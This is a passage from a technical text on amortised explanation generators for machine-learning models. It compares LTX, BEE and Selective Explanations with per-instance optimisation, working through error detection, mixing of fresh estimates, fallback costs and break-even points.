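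In a published example, removing the top 20% of pixels in the original map changed $f$'s prediction. After four steps of fine-tuning the generator, removing only the top 10% was enough. Barkan and colleagues do not report the average gain from fine-tuning or any running times, and their main results do not separate its effect from that of the first stage of training. Fine-tuning takes few steps compared with the 300 that Fong and Vedaldi used for each mask, but LTX also has to query $f$ repeatedly to score each version.

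Choosing the best version by a fidelity score also inflates that score. On a convolutional network, LTX had a clear lead on the test used to make the choice (8.65 against 12.31 for the best competitor; lower is better). On the insertion test, which was not used for the choice, LTX scored 50.52 and the older Grad-CAM scored 51.50.

*BEE* (2024) reports results before and after fine-tuning, though for a different kind of method. BEE compares each image with uninformative substitutes, such as a blurred copy, and learns which substitutes give the best explanations. On a vision transformer, fine-tuning for each image improved the insertion score from 51.13 to 51.36 and the deletion score from 10.94 to 10.76. The best competing method scored 49.31 and 12.89, so nearly all of BEE's lead came from the shared training. Fine-tuning also requires BEE to try substitutes one after another instead of all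 at once. AHA gained more from its three steps. Because the gain differs between methods, a developer should measure it on a sample of inputs before refining all of them.

### Finding the explanations that need help

A cheaper design spends the extra computation only where the generator is likely to be wrong. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, tested two ways to predict this for generators of Shapley values. One trains 20 generators with different random seeds and measures how much their scores for an input vary:

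$$s(x) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \text{Var}\big(g^{(1)}(x)_i, \dots, g^{(20)}(x)_i\big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of features. (The published formula also divides by the number of generators, which does not affect the ranking of inputs.) The other trains a small network to predict the squared difference between the generator's scores and a sampled estimate.

Both methods can misjudge the generator's error. If the teacher adds 0.2 to every score, all 20 generators learn the same error, so they agree even though they are all wrong. The error predictor learns from noisy estimates, so it may flag inputs where the estimate is unusually noisy, even if the generator is right.

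The researchers compared both with the actual error, using reference scores from a much longer computation. The table gives rank correlations with that error, then the generator's average squared error on all inputs and on the half that looked most reliable:

| Data | Variation among 20 generators | Error predictor | Error, all inputs | Error, most reliable half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.014 | below 0.003 |
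| News sharing | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.032 | below 0.025 |
| Toxic text | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.032 | below 0.007 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.11 | below 0.07 |

On the two text datasets, sorting the inputs by predicted error worked almost as well as sorting them by true error. The error predictor did poorly on the news data, a table with 58 features per article, where sorting by the variation among generators worked better.

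For inputs above a threshold, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compute a fresh sampled estimate $r(x)$ and mix it with the generator's scores:

$$e(x) = \lambda\, g(x) + (1 - \lambda)\, r(x)$$

Suppose the true score is 0.4 and the generator returns 0.7, a squared error of 0.09. The fresh estimate is right on average but has a variance of 0.06. A mixture that gives the generator weight $\lambda$ and the fresh estimate weight $1-\lambda$ has an expected squared error of $0.09\lambda^2 + 0.06(1-\lambda)^2$. This is lowest at $\lambda = 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09) = 0.4$, where it is 0.036. The mixture then has a lower expected error than either explanation alone, even though the generator is the worse of the two.

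In practice nobody knows the true score, so the method estimates $\lambda$ from a second sampled estimate $r'$. It sorts a set of calibration inputs into groups with similar predicted error and computes one $\lambda$ for each group:

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_x \big\langle r(x) - r'(x),\; r(x) - g(x) \big\rangle}{\sum_x \lVert g(x) - r(x) \rVert^2}$$

When the estimates are independent and unbiased, on average the numerator equals the noise in $r$ and the denominator equals that noise plus the generator's squared error, as in the example. The second estimate must come from a separate run, because reusing the first would make the numerator zero and give the generator's scores no weight.

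Mixing the generator's explanation with a fresh estimate matters most when the fresh estimate is poor. On the news and toxic-text data, the fresh sampled estimates were less accurate than the generator's explanations. Replacing flagged explanations with the fresh estimates raised the overall error, while mixing the two lowered it. On Yelp, using the mixture for the 20% of reviews with the highest predicted error cut the error of the worst 5% of explanations by about 30%.

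Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested fidelity by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how far $f$'s accuracy fell. When 60% of Yelp reviews got the mixture, the fall over the top 30% of words was close to that for the reference scores. However, the generator they started with was weak, and a better one would leave less to correct. Theirs was a linear layer on top of $f$'s own representations, trained on 2,000 reviews. Its rank correlation with the reference scores was only about 0.2, compared with 0.61 for Yang and colleagues' generator.

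The same detectors should work for a recurrent generator, since they need only its scores and some representation of the input. But the detectors and the generator both learn from the old $f$. After $f$ changes, the detectors can rate a stale explanation as reliable, and $\lambda$ can give it too much weight, so regular audits are still necessary.

### The fallback sets the average

Suppose the generator takes 10 milliseconds for every input, and a fraction $q$ of inputs also go to an optimiser that takes 10 seconds. With $q = 0.1$, the average time is

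$$c_g + q\, c_o = 0.01 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.01 \text{ seconds}$$

The optimiser accounts for 99% of the average time. Making the generator ten times faster would lower the average only to 1.001 seconds, while halving the share of inputs that need the optimiser would lower it to 0.51 seconds. However fast the generator is, the whole system can be at most $1/q$ times as fast as the optimiser alone, or ten times here. A developer should therefore work on a better generator, a better detector or a faster fallback rather than a faster generator. If AHA refined only one map in ten, for example, the average would be 0.07 seconds.

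Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the corresponding rule for a limited number of model runs. If a fresh estimate takes $n$ runs and the generator counts as one, a developer with an average budget of $B$ runs per input can fall back on fresh estimates for a fraction $(B-1)/n$ of inputs. Averaging over 12 word orders for a 145-word review takes 1,741 runs, so with an average budget of 175 runs per review, the developer can compute fresh estimates for 10% of reviews.

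The break-even point rises too, because the optimiser still does part of the work:

$$N^* = \frac{C}{(1-q)\,c_o - c_g}$$

With 4.5 hours of training and the times above, it rises from about 1,620 explanations without a fallback to about 1,800 with one.

Explanations can miss their deadlines even when the average computation time looks acceptable. If one heartbeat arrives every second, a single machine receives 1.01 seconds of work per second and falls further behind. If the fallback runs on a second machine, that machine gets a ten-second job every ten seconds on average, so it has no spare time to clear the queue that forms when jobs randomly bunch together. The developer therefore needs two machines for the fallback or a smaller $q$. Users can see the generator's explanation at once, marked as provisional, and get the better one when it is ready.

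### When to use which

Per-instance optimisation usually finishes first on a small, fixed set of inputs, as it did on the smallest sets in the time-series tests. If nobody knows how many explanations users will want, the developer can start with the optimiser and train a generator only after $N^*$ explanations, which avoids wasting training time if demand stops earlier. If demand continues, this approach takes exactly $C$ longer than training the generator at the start, so the total time is less than twice as long. The saved explanations can also serve as training labels, which lowers $C$.

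A generator can be worth training well before the break-even point if explanations are needed by a deadline. An exact explanation that takes 17.9 seconds, like the one for a heartbeat in *GRAIL*, is useless to someone who needs it within a second. But if $f$ provides gradients, a method such as LeGrad can meet the deadline without any training, so AHA is worth training only if its explanations are more faithful.

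Frequent changes to $f$ favour fresh optimisation because the generator has to be retrained after each one. At 2,000 maps a week and one update a week, AHA would save time over MDA but not over TIS. Reusing an old generator may avoid some of this retraining. *TVE* (2023) describes an image explainer that trains on a publicly available model and can then explain versions that others have fine-tuned for new tasks. However, the white circle example shows that a reused generator can work well on most images and still miss what the update introduced.

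A wrong explanation often does more harm than a better one costs to compute. In the audit described earlier, the generator failed 20% of the time and the optimiser 10%. If a processor costs $2 an hour, the optimiser's extra ten seconds cost about half a cent, so it is worth using whenever a wrong explanation does more than about 6 cents of harm. Someone who has been refused a loan should get the optimiser's explanation. A generator makes more sense for screening millions of predictions, where an analyst will check anything unusual with a slower method.

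This choice assumes that a trustworthy optimiser exists. Without one, the developer has no fallback and cannot measure the amortisation gap. Pan and colleagues argue that a generator can be no better than the teacher it learns from. That is true for systematic errors but not for random ones, which average out. A developer who distrusts the available teachers can train on $f$'s outputs directly, as FEX does. For explanations in words, there is usually no optimiser, and repeated sampling is the practical substitute.
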